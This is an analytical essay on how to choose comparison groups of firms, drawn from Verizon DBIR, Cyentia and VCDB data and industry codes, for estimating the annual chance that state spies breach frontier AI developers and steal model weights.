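# Choosing comparison firms to estimate how often AI developers are breached by state spies

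## What is a breach base rate, and why does it need a reference class?

A breach base rate is how often firms of a given kind suffer data breaches, before considering the particulars of any one firm. Here, the quantity to estimate is the chance per year that a state intelligence service breaks into a frontier AI developer and takes something. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models.

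Security planners want the base rate mainly because of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the developer cannot take it back. To decide how much to spend on guarding them, a planner needs to know roughly whether theft is a remote possibility or something to expect within a few years. If the annual chance of a breach is p, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one breach in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An annual chance of 2% comes to about 10% over five years, and 10% comes to about 41%. The same formula gives the chance that at least one of five developers is breached in a single year, but those breaches are probably not independent, because a spy service that finds a flaw in software all five use could enter several of them at once.

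There are too few frontier AI developers to estimate a breach rate reliably from their own history. Suppose six companies have each done this work for five years, giving thirty firm-years (a firm-year is one firm observed for one year), and nobody knows of a successful state breach in that time. If the true rate were 5% a year, a record this clean would still occur about one time in five. At 10% a year, it would occur about one time in twenty-four. The record therefore rules out very high rates but little else, and it is only as reliable as the developers' ability to notice intruders and willingness to disclose them. So analysts use the breach frequency of a group of other firms, called the reference class.

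### Shares and rates

Breach statistics depend on the distinction between incidents and breaches. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), a digest of the American telecoms company's yearly Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR), defines an incident as any security event that harms the secrecy, accuracy or availability of information. A breach is an incident in which someone unauthorized is confirmed to have obtained data. Flooding a website with traffic until it goes down is usually only an incident, while copying a customer list is a breach if investigators confirm it. Suspected copying doesn't count, which matters with spies because they have good reason to leave investigators unsure.

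Analysts use two measures of espionage, and they are easy to confuse:

espionage share = espionage breaches / all recorded breaches

espionage rate = espionage breaches / firm-years

In an invented class of 50 firms observed for four years, or 200 firm-years, criminals cause 36 breaches and spies cause 4. We can change the criminals' behavior first, then everyone's.

| Invented class of 50 firms over four years | All breaches | Espionage breaches | Espionage share | Espionage rate per firm-year |
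|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 4 | 10% | 2% |
| Criminal breaches rise from 36 to 76 | 80 | 4 | 5% | 2% |
| Criminals and spies both double their breaches | 80 | 8 | 10% | 4% |

In the middle row, the share halves even though the spies have done nothing differently. In the bottom row, the share looks stable while the danger from spies has doubled. The share is the number to use when a firm has found a breach and wants to know who was behind it, but a planner asking whether spies will get in this year needs the rate.

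The espionage rate equals the espionage share multiplied by the overall breach rate (all breaches divided by firm-years). In the starting case, 10% of 0.2 breaches per firm-year gives 2%. This calculation works only if the share and the overall rate describe the same firms and count the same kind of event. It is appealing because shares are easy to find and an overall rate is at least available.

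These measures differ from what a planner wants to know in two more ways. First, Verizon's analysts code theft for a commercial rival as espionage, along with theft for a state, but they code state hackers who steal money, as North Korea's do, under financial motives. Second, the measures count only recorded breaches. The recording probability is the chance that a breach is detected, attributed and entered in the dataset. If that chance were one in four for espionage, a recorded rate of 2% would correspond to a true rate of 8%.

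### The reference class problem

A homeowner asks how likely burglars are to break into her house this year. Police figures for her neighborhood show 4 break-ins per 100 homes. She has an alarm, and an insurer's figures for homes with alarms across the city show 1 per 100. Her own house has had no break-ins in five years, a rate of zero. All three figures are correct and each describes a group that includes her house, but the rates differ.

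The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this problem in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). He advised using the narrowest class for which one can compile reliable statistics. That rules out the homeowner's own five years, which are far too few to be reliable. It also favors the neighborhood over the whole city, since the neighborhood is narrower and the police have counted enough break-ins there. But it doesn't settle whether she should use the neighborhood or homes with alarms, because neither group contains the other. Ideally she would use alarmed homes in her neighborhood, but nobody has counted break-ins at those.

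An analyst studying AI developers may have decent figures for software companies and for firms whose secrets foreign governments want, but nothing reliable for firms that belong to both classes. Following Reichenbach, many philosophers hold that the analyst can't infer anything in that position. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, argues that one may still draw a conclusion from accurate figures for two overlapping classes. If Thorn is right, the analyst still has to decide how to combine the two figures, and statisticians have several methods for doing so.

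On the frequency interpretation, a probability is a frequency in some class, so it depends on which class one chooses. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the other main interpretations of probability have the same problem. The classical interpretation defines probability as a fraction of equally possible cases, and the fraction changes with how one divides up the cases. On the propensity interpretation, a probability is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, and someone must decide which features belong to the set-up. The logical interpretation treats probability as a relation between a claim and a body of evidence, so someone must choose which evidence to use.

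Subjectivists, who treat a probability as a degree of belief, seem best placed to avoid the reference class problem. A security officer can just announce that she is 3% confident of a state breach this year. Hájek grants that a subjectivist who accepts any consistent set of beliefs avoids the problem, but the resulting theory gives no guidance on what to believe. Once the officer says that her 3% should reflect known frequencies, she has to say which ones. Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional on some description. "4% given the neighborhood" and "1% given the alarm" then don't contradict each other, so there is no puzzle about which is the true figure. He concedes that this doesn't settle which one the homeowner should act on. So a breach estimate such as "2% a year" is incomplete until its author names the class of firms behind it.

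Later work has mostly shifted the problem rather than solved it. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), a reply to the philosopher Fuller, accepts Hájek's point and holds that the real question is which objective facts should constrain a person's degree of belief. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) is more hopeful about forecasters who make a great many individual predictions at once. In that situation, statistical tools can shrink the problem considerably but cannot solve it for one individual. These tools suit an insurer with a million policies much better than an analyst with half a dozen frontier AI developers, and I see no statistical method in this literature that would spare that analyst from judging which firms are relevantly alike.

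### Three datasets

Verizon compiles its annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) from anonymized cases supplied by almost a hundred contributors, including incident response companies, police forces and insurers. It classifies victims using the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), whose codes range from two digits for a broad sector to six for a narrow trade, and usually uses the two-digit codes. The latest edition, the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), covers more than 31,000 incidents between November 1, 2024 and October 31, 2025, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed breaches.

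Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report gives the number of breaches in each sector and the share motivated by espionage, but not the number of firms at risk, so it doesn't provide a breach rate. Utilities had 597 breaches, 71% of them motivated by espionage, or about 424. Manufacturers had 2,713, of which 15% were espionage, or about 407. The espionage counts are nearly equal, although the shares differ almost fivefold. The typical utility probably faces a higher rate of espionage breaches, because there are far more manufacturers than utilities, but showing this requires firm counts from another source.

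The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, bases its *Information Risk Insights Study* (IRIS) on the insurance data company Zywave's collection of over 150,000 incidents, gathered from breach disclosures, company filings, lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. It sorts victims by NAICS sector and annual revenue. Unlike Verizon, it also estimates an annual probability. The 2025 IRIS estimates that a typical firm's chance of having at least one significant incident in the next year rose from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024. Those incidents include ransomware, accidental leaks and system failures, so the figure is not a breach rate in Verizon's sense. It is even less a measure of espionage, because public filings seldom identify the attacker.

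The rate also depends on which firms are counted in the denominator. Nobody knows how many organizations exist worldwide, so Cyentia's analysts divide by the number that already appear in the incident database. Suppose only 20 of the 50 firms in the invented class above had ever had a recorded incident. Dropping the other 30 cuts the exposure from 200 firm-years to 80, so the same four breaches give an espionage rate of 5% instead of 2%. Cyentia defends the choice on the grounds that firms prone to future incidents have probably had one already, and that risk managers should prefer the cautious figure. That is reasonable for an ordinary company's budget, but less so for a comparison with AI developers, because the method leaves out some firms that Cyentia describes as extremely secure or lucky, and the secure ones may be the best comparison.

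The VERIS Community Database (VCDB) is an open collection of publicly reported cases that Verizon runs and volunteers help to code. Its advantage over the DBIR, which offers only totals, is that anyone can read the individual records. Coders can enter the victim's industry as a NAICS code, but the whole victim section is optional. Verizon says its staff choose most cases at random from a queue, with a preference for recent ones, but deliberately add healthcare cases and some priority incidents. In its tally for 2016, 516 of 1,996 cases were healthcare selections. Random choice within a sector should roughly preserve the share of that sector's cases that are espionage, while making any breach rate too low by an amount that depends on how many cases the coders skipped.

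The VCDB rules also set a low bar for a breach. An attacker who guesses one password has caused a data disclosure, even if they take nothing else. A single record of an "espionage breach" can therefore cover anything from one stolen login to the theft of a decade of research.

Verizon encourages readers to use these records to estimate risk. Its *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) has an appendix on doing so with the VCDB, and the 2026 edition has one on using the DBIR for security decisions. Still, none of the three sources gives an espionage rate by itself. Analysts have to combine a share from one source with a rate or a count of firms from another, and check each time that both cover the same firms.

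### Five tests for a comparison class

The following tests make "relevantly alike" specific enough to apply to a candidate class.

1. The same kind of attacker wants something similar from these firms. Cyentia used the threat-monitoring service Feedly to list the groups behind the most incidents in three sectors during 2024. The top three for healthcare were criminal extortion groups. For the public sector they were GhostEmperor, Volt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon, all of which researchers link to China. A hospital's breach frequency is mostly a fact about extortion, and it would be a poor guide to theft of model weights even if hospitals and AI developers had identical networks.

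2. The firms defend themselves about as well as the developer does. This one is hard to check, since none of the datasets has a usable measure of defenses before the attack. Cyentia found that the annual chance of an incident more than doubled for firms with under $100 million in revenue and fell for those above $100 billion, and could only speculate that bigger security budgets explain part of the difference.

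3. Exposure is similar, in size, staff, suppliers and use of cloud services. Size alone moves the figure a great deal: in Cyentia's estimates, firms with more than $100 billion in revenue have 3.46 times the median probability of an incident, and firms with under $10 million have 0.60 times. Suppliers matter as well, as 48% of the breaches in the 2026 DBIR involved a third party.

4. The firms have a similar duty to report. Cyentia attributes the public sector's high incident frequency to disclosure requirements stricter than those on private companies, and Verizon warns that reporting rules affect how any industry looks in its data. Breach notification laws mostly concern personal data. A company that loses customer records has to tell people, whereas one that loses a design or a set of weights may be able to keep quiet.

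5. There are enough cases to count. Verizon lists 70 breaches in mining with an espionage share of 1%, which is a single case, and one more would double it. Four espionage breaches in 200 firm-years give a rate of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. With 40 breaches in 2,000 firm-years the rate is the same and the interval narrows to between 1.4% and 2.7%. The trouble is that every restriction an analyst adds to satisfy the tests on attackers, defenses, exposure and reporting removes cases, so a class that fits a frontier AI developer closely will usually be one with very few espionage breaches on record.

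## Do the information and professional services categories describe AI developers?

Using a whole NAICS sector is the quickest way to get plenty of cases. An AI developer could fall under either sector 51, Information, or sector 54, Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services, which Verizon shortens to Professional. In Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR), the espionage share was 16% in Information and 5% in Professional, so the choice of sector alone can change the answer threefold.

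### Which code does an AI developer get?

NAICS classifies each establishment (a single place of business) by its main activity, usually the one that brings in the most revenue. No American agency assigns companies official codes. The Census Bureau assigns one for its own statistics, a company picks one when it registers to sell to the government, and whoever enters a breach in a dataset picks one for the victim. These three codes can differ for the same company.

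Three industries in sector 51 could fit a frontier AI developer:

- Software publishers (513210) design and distribute software and support the people who buy it.
- Computing infrastructure providers, data processing and web hosting firms (518210) supply the machines on which clients store data or run programs.
- Web search portals and other information services (519290) include sites that use a search engine to keep a searchable database of internet content.

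Two groups in sector 54 could fit as well:

- Computer systems design firms (5415) write software for a particular customer, or plan systems that combine hardware, software and communications.
- Scientific research and development firms (5417) do original research, or use research findings to create new products.

A company that trains a model, charges for access to it and sells a chat assistant falls partly under both categories. Judged by revenue, it probably fits best under software publishing or hosting, because its money comes from subscriptions and usage fees. There is also a good case for the research code, based on the work the company does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, sees the core of Anthropic's business plan as using AI to build better AI, which describes a laboratory at least as well as a software company.

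Official records don't settle whether AI developers belong in information or professional services. For 2024, Anthropic entered code 541600, which covers management, scientific and technical consulting, in the Department of Labor's *Form 5500* (2025), the yearly return that American employers file for their retirement plans. That code is in sector 54, but it groups Anthropic with management consultants, and filers can also choose codes for software publishers and scientific research. The choice has few consequences, so the company probably didn't consider it carefully.

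The records for OpenAI are even less informative. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a private copy of a federal award record, covers an agreement under which OpenAI's public sector arm builds prototype AI for national security. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* covers a one-year agreement, worth up to $3.5 million, to train U.S. Cyber Command on an AI platform. Both awards are "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the usual procurement rules, and both records give the industry code as "Not Reported". Granted AI's *Openai Inc*, an aggregator's profile of the OpenAI nonprofit, gives the code U40, but that comes from a separate scheme for classifying charities, which doesn't apply to breach datasets.

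By contrast, HigherGov's *Perplexity Ai* shows that Perplexity registered as a federal contractor in July 2025 with 518210, the hosting code, as its main industry. Perplexity is better known for its AI search service than for training the largest models. Anthropic and Perplexity, two AI companies in the same city, therefore have official codes in different sectors.

Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had filed a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for a stock market listing, so there is now a prospectus to consult. But the industry code the SEC assigns to a company may not show which NAICS sector it belongs to, because the SEC still uses the Standard Industrial Classification, the scheme that NAICS replaced in 1997. That scheme's computer services group combines packaged software and data processing, which NAICS puts in sector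 51, with custom programming, which NAICS puts in sector 54. The SEC files Microsoft under the four-digit code for packaged software, which corresponds to sector 51, but it files Alphabet and Meta under the general code for the whole group, which covers both sectors.

### Developers inside larger companies

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are easier to place in NAICS because search portals, social networks and software publishing all belong to sector 51 (Information). A coder recording a break-in at Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, would probably name Google or Alphabet as the victim and enter an Information code, but the same break-in at Anthropic could be coded in sector 54 (Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services).

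Counting by parent company also changes what a firm-year covers. A year of Alphabet includes its advertising business, video site and cloud service, and a workforce far larger than the group that builds its models. Many of its breaches will have nothing to do with AI. For example, Verizon's chronology of 2025 lists Google among the victims of a campaign in which the criminal group ShinyHunters stole access tokens from Salesloft Drift, a sales tool. The group used them to enter companies' accounts at Salesforce, where many businesses store customer records. A count of breaches of AI developers by parent company would include this one, though customer records would not help anyone copy a model.

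Analysts can also miss a breach of an AI developer. If spies took model weights from an AI laboratory inside a large company and the company disclosed only that someone had entered its corporate network, the record would look like any other breach of a technology company. For a developer with a parent company, an analyst therefore has to decide whether to count the laboratory or the whole company as the unit, and use the same unit for both breaches and firm-years.

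### What else is in sectors 51 and 54?

Software and hosting firms share sector 51 with telephone and internet carriers, film studios, record companies, newspapers, book publishers, broadcasters, streaming services and libraries. Sector 54 is even more mixed, grouping research laboratories and software contractors with law firms, accountants, tax preparers, architects, engineers, advertising agencies, market researchers, translators, photographers and vets.

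Most businesses in both sectors have little that a foreign intelligence service would want, but a few have a great deal. Telecom carriers have records of who calls whom, and law firms hold their clients' plans. A sector's espionage share therefore depends heavily on how many carriers or law firms are in that year's dataset. Verizon publishes its industry results by two-digit industry code and does not break them down further.

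| 2026 DBIR | Information (51) | Professional (54) | All victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1,703 | 3,578 | 31,861 |
| Breaches | 1,099 | 2,558 | 22,625 |
| Breaches, victim has up to 1,000 employees | 202 | 1,380 | 7,153 |
| Breaches, victim has more than 1,000 | 59 | 58 | 466 |
| Breaches, victim's size unknown | 838 | 1,120 | 15,006 |
| Breaches involving insiders | 11% | 3% | 12% |
| Financial motive | 84% | 96% | not used here |
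| Espionage motive | 16% | 5% | about 15% (see below) |

### Reading the motive figures

An analyst can't get the espionage share of breaches by subtracting the financial share from 100%, because Verizon allows one breach to have several motives. If a state-backed group steals designs and then demands a ransom, the breach counts under both espionage and financial gain. The motives for Information (84% financial, 16% espionage and 2% ideology) add up to 102%, and those for Professional add up to 101%. Rounding could explain gaps this small, but in utilities, espionage (71%) and financial gain (36%) add up to 107%.

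The denominator matters more, because Verizon leaves cases with an unknown value out of its percentages. The 16% is therefore a share of the Information breaches with a known motive, not of all 1,099. Verizon doesn't publish the number of breaches with a known motive for either sector, but across the whole dataset it knew the motive in 18,175 of 22,625 breaches, or 80%. If the same proportion held in each sector, Information had about 883 breaches with a known motive, of which about 141 were espionage, and Professional had about 2,055, of which about 103 were espionage. Multiplying the shares by all breaches instead gives 176 and 128. The counts for utilities and manufacturing in the discussion of shares and rates, about 424 and 407, need the same correction, which at 80% reduces them to about 340 and 327.

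The real proportion is probably lower in Information than in Professional. Insiders were involved in 11% of Information breaches but only 3% of Professional ones, and most insider breaches are mistakes, which have no motive. Information also has many cases in a pattern that Verizon calls "Everything Else", a catch-all for records with too little detail to classify, and these records may well lack a motive too.

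Information's espionage share of 16% is close to the average of about 15% across the nineteen sectors for which Verizon's 2026 edition gives motives, weighted by each sector's number of breaches. An analyst who ignored industry altogether would therefore get nearly the same answer as one who used the Information figure. Espionage shares were higher in Retail, at 19%, and in "Other Services", which includes repair shops, hairdressers and churches, at 23%.

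The difference probably comes from how Verizon collects cases, since it's hard to believe that spies care more about shops than about software and telecoms companies. Verizon says that for this edition it expanded its ability to collect data in bulk from major public extortion and espionage campaigns. When spies exploit a flaw in widely used software, they get into whichever organizations run it, and each breach becomes a separate record. Verizon's chronology describes one such case from July 2025, when Chinese groups used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint to reach hundreds of networks. A sector's share therefore partly measures how many of its members ran the vulnerable product.

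The sector figures also cover the whole world. In North America, where most of the leading AI developers are based, espionage accounted for 3% of breaches with a known motive, and financial gain for 98%. Verizon doesn't publish a table of sector by region, so outsiders can't tell what the espionage share was for North American Information companies. It could be above 3%, because American telecom carriers are a known target, but much of the sector's worldwide 16% must come from victims elsewhere. The sector figure is about five times the regional one, and a San Francisco software company belongs to both groups.

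Firm size also complicates the comparison between the two sectors. More than half of the Professional breaches (1,380 of 2,558) hit firms known to have 1,000 employees or fewer. Verizon lists the motive as 100% financial for small firms across all industries. If the small firms in these two sectors had no espionage cases, excluding them leaves only victims that are larger or of unknown size, and the espionage share rises from 16% to about 20% in Information and from 5% to about 11% in Professional. The gap between the sectors then shrinks from threefold to less than twofold.

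That adjustment assumes that motives are missing equally often for firms of every size. It also doesn't show that the remaining firms are large. A firm's size may be unknown only because the case came from a source that didn't record headcounts, and bulk lists of espionage victims may be such a source. In that case, the split between small firms breached by criminals and other firms breached by spies would partly reflect differences between data sources.

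Verizon's size classes can be badly misleading for a company like Anthropic. Its retirement plan had 273 active participants at the start of 2024 and 870 at the end, according to the Department of Labor filing. If that roughly tracks headcount, a breach at the end of 2024 would have gone into Verizon's class of small firms, where the recorded motive is always money, even though few intelligence services would have considered the company a minor target.

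### Salt Typhoon and BRICKSTORM

Two Chinese campaigns show which firms in these sectors attract spies, and what the spies were after.

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group that spent years inside telephone and internet networks. American officials disclosed the campaign in late 2024, and the White House said that December that the group had compromised at least nine American carriers. One of them was Verizon, which publishes the DBIR. The intruders collected records of who had called whom, listened to some calls by people in government and politics, and reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. By August 2025, the FBI said the campaign had affected about 200 American organizations and 80 countries, though not all of the victims were carriers.

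All nine carriers belong in sector 51. Verizon anonymizes its victims, so the DBIR doesn't show how many of the nine are in the 2026 figures. If all nine are, removing them from the estimated 141 espionage breaches would leave 132 among 874 breaches, and the share would fall only from 16% to 15%. If the dataset had 50 carriers from around the world, removing them would leave 91 among 833, or 11%. The named American victims alone are too few to change the Information figure much, but a bulk list of carriers in dozens of countries could raise it by several percentage points.

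For the same reason, the usual margin of error greatly understates the uncertainty about next year's share. For 141 cases among 883, the formula gives 16% plus or minus about 2.4 points. It assumes that breaches are independent, whereas one team working through a list of carriers produces dozens of breaches from a single decision.

Google reported in September 2025 that its Mandiant investigators had been finding BRICKSTORM since March of that year. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that lets intruders return to a network at will. The investigators found it at law firms, outsourcing companies, technology firms and software-as-a-service providers, which run programs for clients over the internet. Google attributed the activity to a group with links to China. The intruders installed the backdoor on network appliances and virtual machine hosts, which often can't run the usual monitoring software,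 and went unnoticed for 393 days on average.

Google suggested that the group had different reasons for targeting different victims. At law firms, the group looked for material on American national security and trade. Service providers could give it a way into their customers' networks, and technology companies had information that could help it find new software flaws. A frontier AI developer resembles the service providers and technology companies, because many businesses send it their data and it has code and research worth stealing.

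The victims of the BRICKSTORM campaign fall under several industry codes, so an analyst who looked at a single sector would see only some of them. The law firms belong in sector 54. The software-as-a-service providers belong in sector 51, unless a coder considers them systems designers and puts them in 54. Most outsourcing companies belong in sector 56, Administrative and Support Services, but Verizon's 2026 figures for that sector show 419 breaches and no espionage share. Either Verizon's contributors had no record of the outsourcing victims, a coder placed them in another sector, or there were only one or two and their share rounded to zero.

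The DBIR covers one year, but the average BRICKSTORM intrusion lasted longer, so a break-in of average length that began on the first day of the period would have been discovered after the period ended.

The type of data spies steal matters as much as which firms they target. Verizon's breach coding scheme has a category called "Secrets", meant for trade secrets, which is the closest category to model weights. It isn't among the four most common types of stolen data in either sector, so it was present in at most 24% of Information breaches and 11% of Professional ones. In other sectors, the share of breaches involving Secrets is surprisingly close to the share involving espionage. The espionage and Secrets shares are 5% and 6% in construction, 15% and 16% in transportation, 19% and 20% in retail, 21% and 19% in education, and 71% and 68% in utilities.

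Some agreement is natural because spies do steal secrets, but some read email or simply wait. A match this close in such different industries makes me suspect that the records were entered in bulk, with every victim of a campaign given the same motive and type of stolen data. If so, a recorded espionage breach in sector 51 is decent evidence that spies got in, but weak evidence that they took anything like a trade secret.

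### Would finer codes help?

An analyst could select VCDB records by longer industry codes, keeping software publishers, hosting firms and research laboratories and dropping newspapers and veterinary practices. The Census Bureau publishes counts of American firms by six-digit industry and by size. With those counts as the denominator, the analyst could at least try to estimate an espionage rate for software publishers.

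Coders may enter as few as two digits of a NAICS code, and a record marked only "51" doesn't show whether the victim was a software company. The codes also changed in the 2022 revision of NAICS. Software publishers moved from 511210 to 513210, and the old code for internet publishing and web search was split among several new ones. A search for 513210 alone would miss software companies recorded under the old code.

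The larger obstacle is the small number of cases. If VCDB breaches are distributed like the DBIR's, and the motive is unknown in a fifth of them, every 1,000 breaches would include about 49 in Information, of which about 6 would be known espionage, and about 113 in Professional, of which about 5 would be. Even 10,000 breaches would include only about 60 known espionage cases in Information and 45 in Professional. If a sixth of the Information cases involved software publishers, there would be 10, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 18. Chance alone could therefore put the estimated rate off by about a factor of two in either direction, even before accounting for missing codes and cases that nobody made public.

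Those 10 cases would still be worth reading one by one to see whether the intruders reached source code or only an email account, and to drop the cases that do not resemble a theft of model weights. That is a sensible use of the VCDB, but it would produce a small set of cases chosen by judgment, not a frequency for the sector.

### Sector labels in insurance claims

Insurers' claims are another possible source, but they often use different industry labels. NetDiligence, an American company that collects cyber insurance claims for an annual study, has a "Technology" sector, but NAICS has no such sector. A software publisher (51), an IT contractor (54) and a maker of network equipment (in manufacturing) could all plausibly fall into it, so an analyst can't treat the difference between a Technology figure from a claims study and an Information figure from the DBIR as a trend.

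The labels can affect the DBIR as well. Verizon lists NetDiligence and several insurers among its contributors, and says that it converts some contributors' records to its own scheme. Contributors also remove anything that identifies the victim, so someone or some rule must decide whether an unnamed "Technology" company belongs in sector 51 or 54. Verizon doesn't publish that rule, and because the two sectors have such different espionage shares, the choice could affect estimates based on either one.

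Claims data can also miss espionage. Insurers pay for ransoms, interrupted business, lawyers and notices to customers. If foreign spies copy a company's designs, the company may have none of those costs and may never file a claim. A Technology category could therefore be a fair guide to ransomware at software companies but include almost no cases of espionage.

### Information against the five tests

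The Information category partly matches AI developers in who attacks them and what the attackers want. Software companies hold valuable code, the nearest equivalent to model weights. Telecom carriers are a closer match than they first appear, because AI developers store the private conversations of many users, including officials, and a state service that taps phones would presumably want to read them. The estimate covers any theft by a state service that breaks in, so stealing chat records would count. Film studios, newspapers and libraries fit much less well.

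These firms' defenses are largely unknown. Salt Typhoon got into telephone carriers mostly through known flaws and weak settings in network equipment, according to the governments that investigated it. Carriers' networks contain equipment of many ages, accumulated over decades of mergers. Anthropic hasn't inherited a network like that, though its fast growth creates other problems. Carriers' breach records could therefore exaggerate a young AI developer's exposure to that kind of intrusion, and an analyst who can't remove the carriers from the information category can't correct for this.

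Exposure is hard to compare because Verizon knows the victim's size in only 261 of the 1,099 Information breaches. Anthropic's finances are also unusual, with about $131 billion on hand and computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus. A developer that depends this much on bought computing has to trust its suppliers' security as well as its own. Verizon's third-party breaches include those involving a supplier that holds the victim's data, a risk that software and hosting firms probably share with AI developers more than most companies do.

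AI developers and Information companies have similar reporting duties only for personal data, which was involved in 39% of Information breaches. American telecommunications carriers must tell the Federal Communications Commission about breaches of customer records. No comparable rule requires a private company to report stolen model weights, but going public would change this for Anthropic. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO*, reports that the company plans to begin trading later this year. American listed companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material, unless the attorney general finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. A theft of Anthropic's model weights, its main product, would surely be material. Going public would therefore make Anthropic more like the listed software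 companies in sector 51, and less like OpenAI for as long as OpenAI stays private.

The sector has enough cases, roughly 141 espionage breaches in a year, but many of them may come from a few campaigns.

Information is the better of the two sectors if an analyst must choose one. But spies account for 16% of its discovered breaches, which is close to the average for all industries, so using the sector instead of that average changes the estimate little. The share for an American developer could be much lower, since the North American figure is 3%. I would use the Information figure as a rough check on that share, with a range at least as wide as 3% to 20%.

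### Professional services against the five tests

The professional services category matches AI developers less well than the information category on almost every checkable test. Most of the sector consists of small firms facing extortionists, and their experience doesn't show how interested an intelligence service would be in an AI developer. The sector's 5% espionage share is mostly a result of that mix. It isn't evidence that research laboratories or law firms have little to fear from spies, and BRICKSTORM is good evidence that law firms are at risk.

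This sector also does poorly on the reporting test. Only 14% of its breaches involved personal data, so fewer of its victims would have had a legal duty to tell the public. Clients may insist on being told, but a law firm has strong reasons not to tell anyone else. The sector had 2,558 breaches, but only about 103 were espionage and only 58 involved a firm known to have more than 1,000 employees.

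Anthropic's own filing places the company in the Professional sector, but the DBIR's 5% figure for that sector shouldn't be used in an estimate for a frontier AI developer, because it doesn't separate the relevant firms from accountants and vets. The research laboratories in 5417 and the software contractors in 5415 are worth keeping as comparisons, since they do some of the same work as an AI developer. Law firms are useful for a narrower purpose, which is to show how a patient intruder behaves toward a firm that holds other people's secrets.

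## Are semiconductor makers and defense contractors a better match?

Chip makers and defense contractors look like a closer match for a frontier AI developer than the Information and Professional sectors, which mix firms that interest spies with thousands that don't. Foreign governments have wanted chip and defense designs for decades. They steal plans for processors and fighter jets to catch up in technologies they consider essential, and they could want model weights for the same reason. Criminals have less use for such things, since few buyers could use them.

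Theft from defense contractors is well documented. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors* (2014) cites a report by the security company Mandiant that traced break-ins at 141 or more organizations to one unit of China's People's Liberation Army. The unit stole blueprints, manufacturing processes and test results, and its victims included aerospace and satellite companies. The committee also cites a press account that Chinese military hackers stole information about drones, satellites and combat helicopters from the contractor QinetiQ.

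### Neither group has its own slice

Companies that fabricate chips fall under NAICS 3344, semiconductor and other electronic component manufacturing. Verizon's two-digit figures group them with all other manufacturers (31–33), including bakeries, paper mills and car plants.

Many of the best-known chip companies, including Nvidia and Qualcomm, design chips and pay other firms to make them. American statisticians have argued for years about whether a company that outsources all its production belongs in manufacturing or wholesale trade, and someone classifying it by its staff's work could reasonably choose engineering or research, both in sector 54 (professional services). For 2026, Verizon gives an espionage share of 15% for manufacturing and 5% for professional services. For wholesale trade, it lists financial motives in 100% of breaches and gives no espionage share. The same break-in could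 therefore be counted in a sector where espionage is fairly common or in one where it's almost unknown. Suppliers that sell chip design software are classified as software publishers, in sector 51.

Defense contractors fall under even more industry codes, because the label describes a firm's customer rather than its trade. A missile maker falls under manufacturing, an IT contractor under professional services, an airline that carries troops under transportation, and a firm that cleans barracks under administrative services. Any combination of two-digit codes that covers defense contractors also includes far more firms that have never worked for the military.

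Defense contractors have an advantage over every other group considered so far because their customer knows who they are. The Defense Department had more than 10,000 cleared contractors (firms the government has approved to handle classified information) at the time of the Senate inquiry. If officials count intrusions among a known list of firms, they can calculate an intrusion rate.

### Manufacturing's espionage share in four editions

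An analyst who wants a figure for chip makers may settle for the one for all manufacturing, which has varied enormously. The last two columns of the table show what each share would imply if a hypothetical 10% of manufacturers were breached each year.

| DBIR edition | Manufacturing breaches | Espionage share | Implied espionage rate per firm-year | Chance of at least one in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
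| 2017 | fewer than 620 | 94% | 9.4% | 39% |
| 2024 | 849 | 3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 1,607 | 20% | 2% | 10% |
| 2026 | 2,713 | 15% | 1.5% | 7% |

The 94% comes from the security news site CyberScoop (2017), which also gives 620 "data breach incidents" for manufacturing. These can't all have been breaches, because 94% of 620 would be 583 espionage breaches, and Verizon's figures imply only about 420 across every industry. Its *2017 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2017) says espionage accounted for 21% of all breaches, and its *Cyberespionage and ransomware attacks are on the increase* (2017) puts the whole dataset at nearly 2,000 breaches. The 620 is probably the number of incidents, and the 94% must refer to a much smaller number of breaches.

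The types of data stolen from manufacturers changed as much as the motives. In the 2017 edition, about 91% of the stolen data was proprietary information that Verizon codes as Secrets. In the 2026 edition, Secrets isn't among the four most common types, so it was present in at most 17% of manufacturers' breaches.

Spies are unlikely to have lost interest in factories between 2016 and 2023 and then regained it within a year. Meanwhile, crime against manufacturers increased. Verizon attributes the latest rise in manufacturing breaches largely to ransomware, malicious software that criminals use to lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. Each additional ransomware case lowers espionage's share of breaches.

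Verizon's analysts also decide how many of those ransomware cases to count. Criminal groups post the names of victims who refuse to pay, so anyone can compile long lists of them. According to the *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025), the analysts used only a sample of their ransomware records so that these cases wouldn't swamp the rest of the data. That edition had a known motive for 8,045 of its 12,195 breaches. If the proportion was the same in manufacturing, the 20% represents about 212 espionage cases out of 1,060. Including another 500 ransomware cases from manufacturers would have lowered the share to 14%. The sampling is sensible for a report about security in general, but it makes the share depend partly on an editorial decision.

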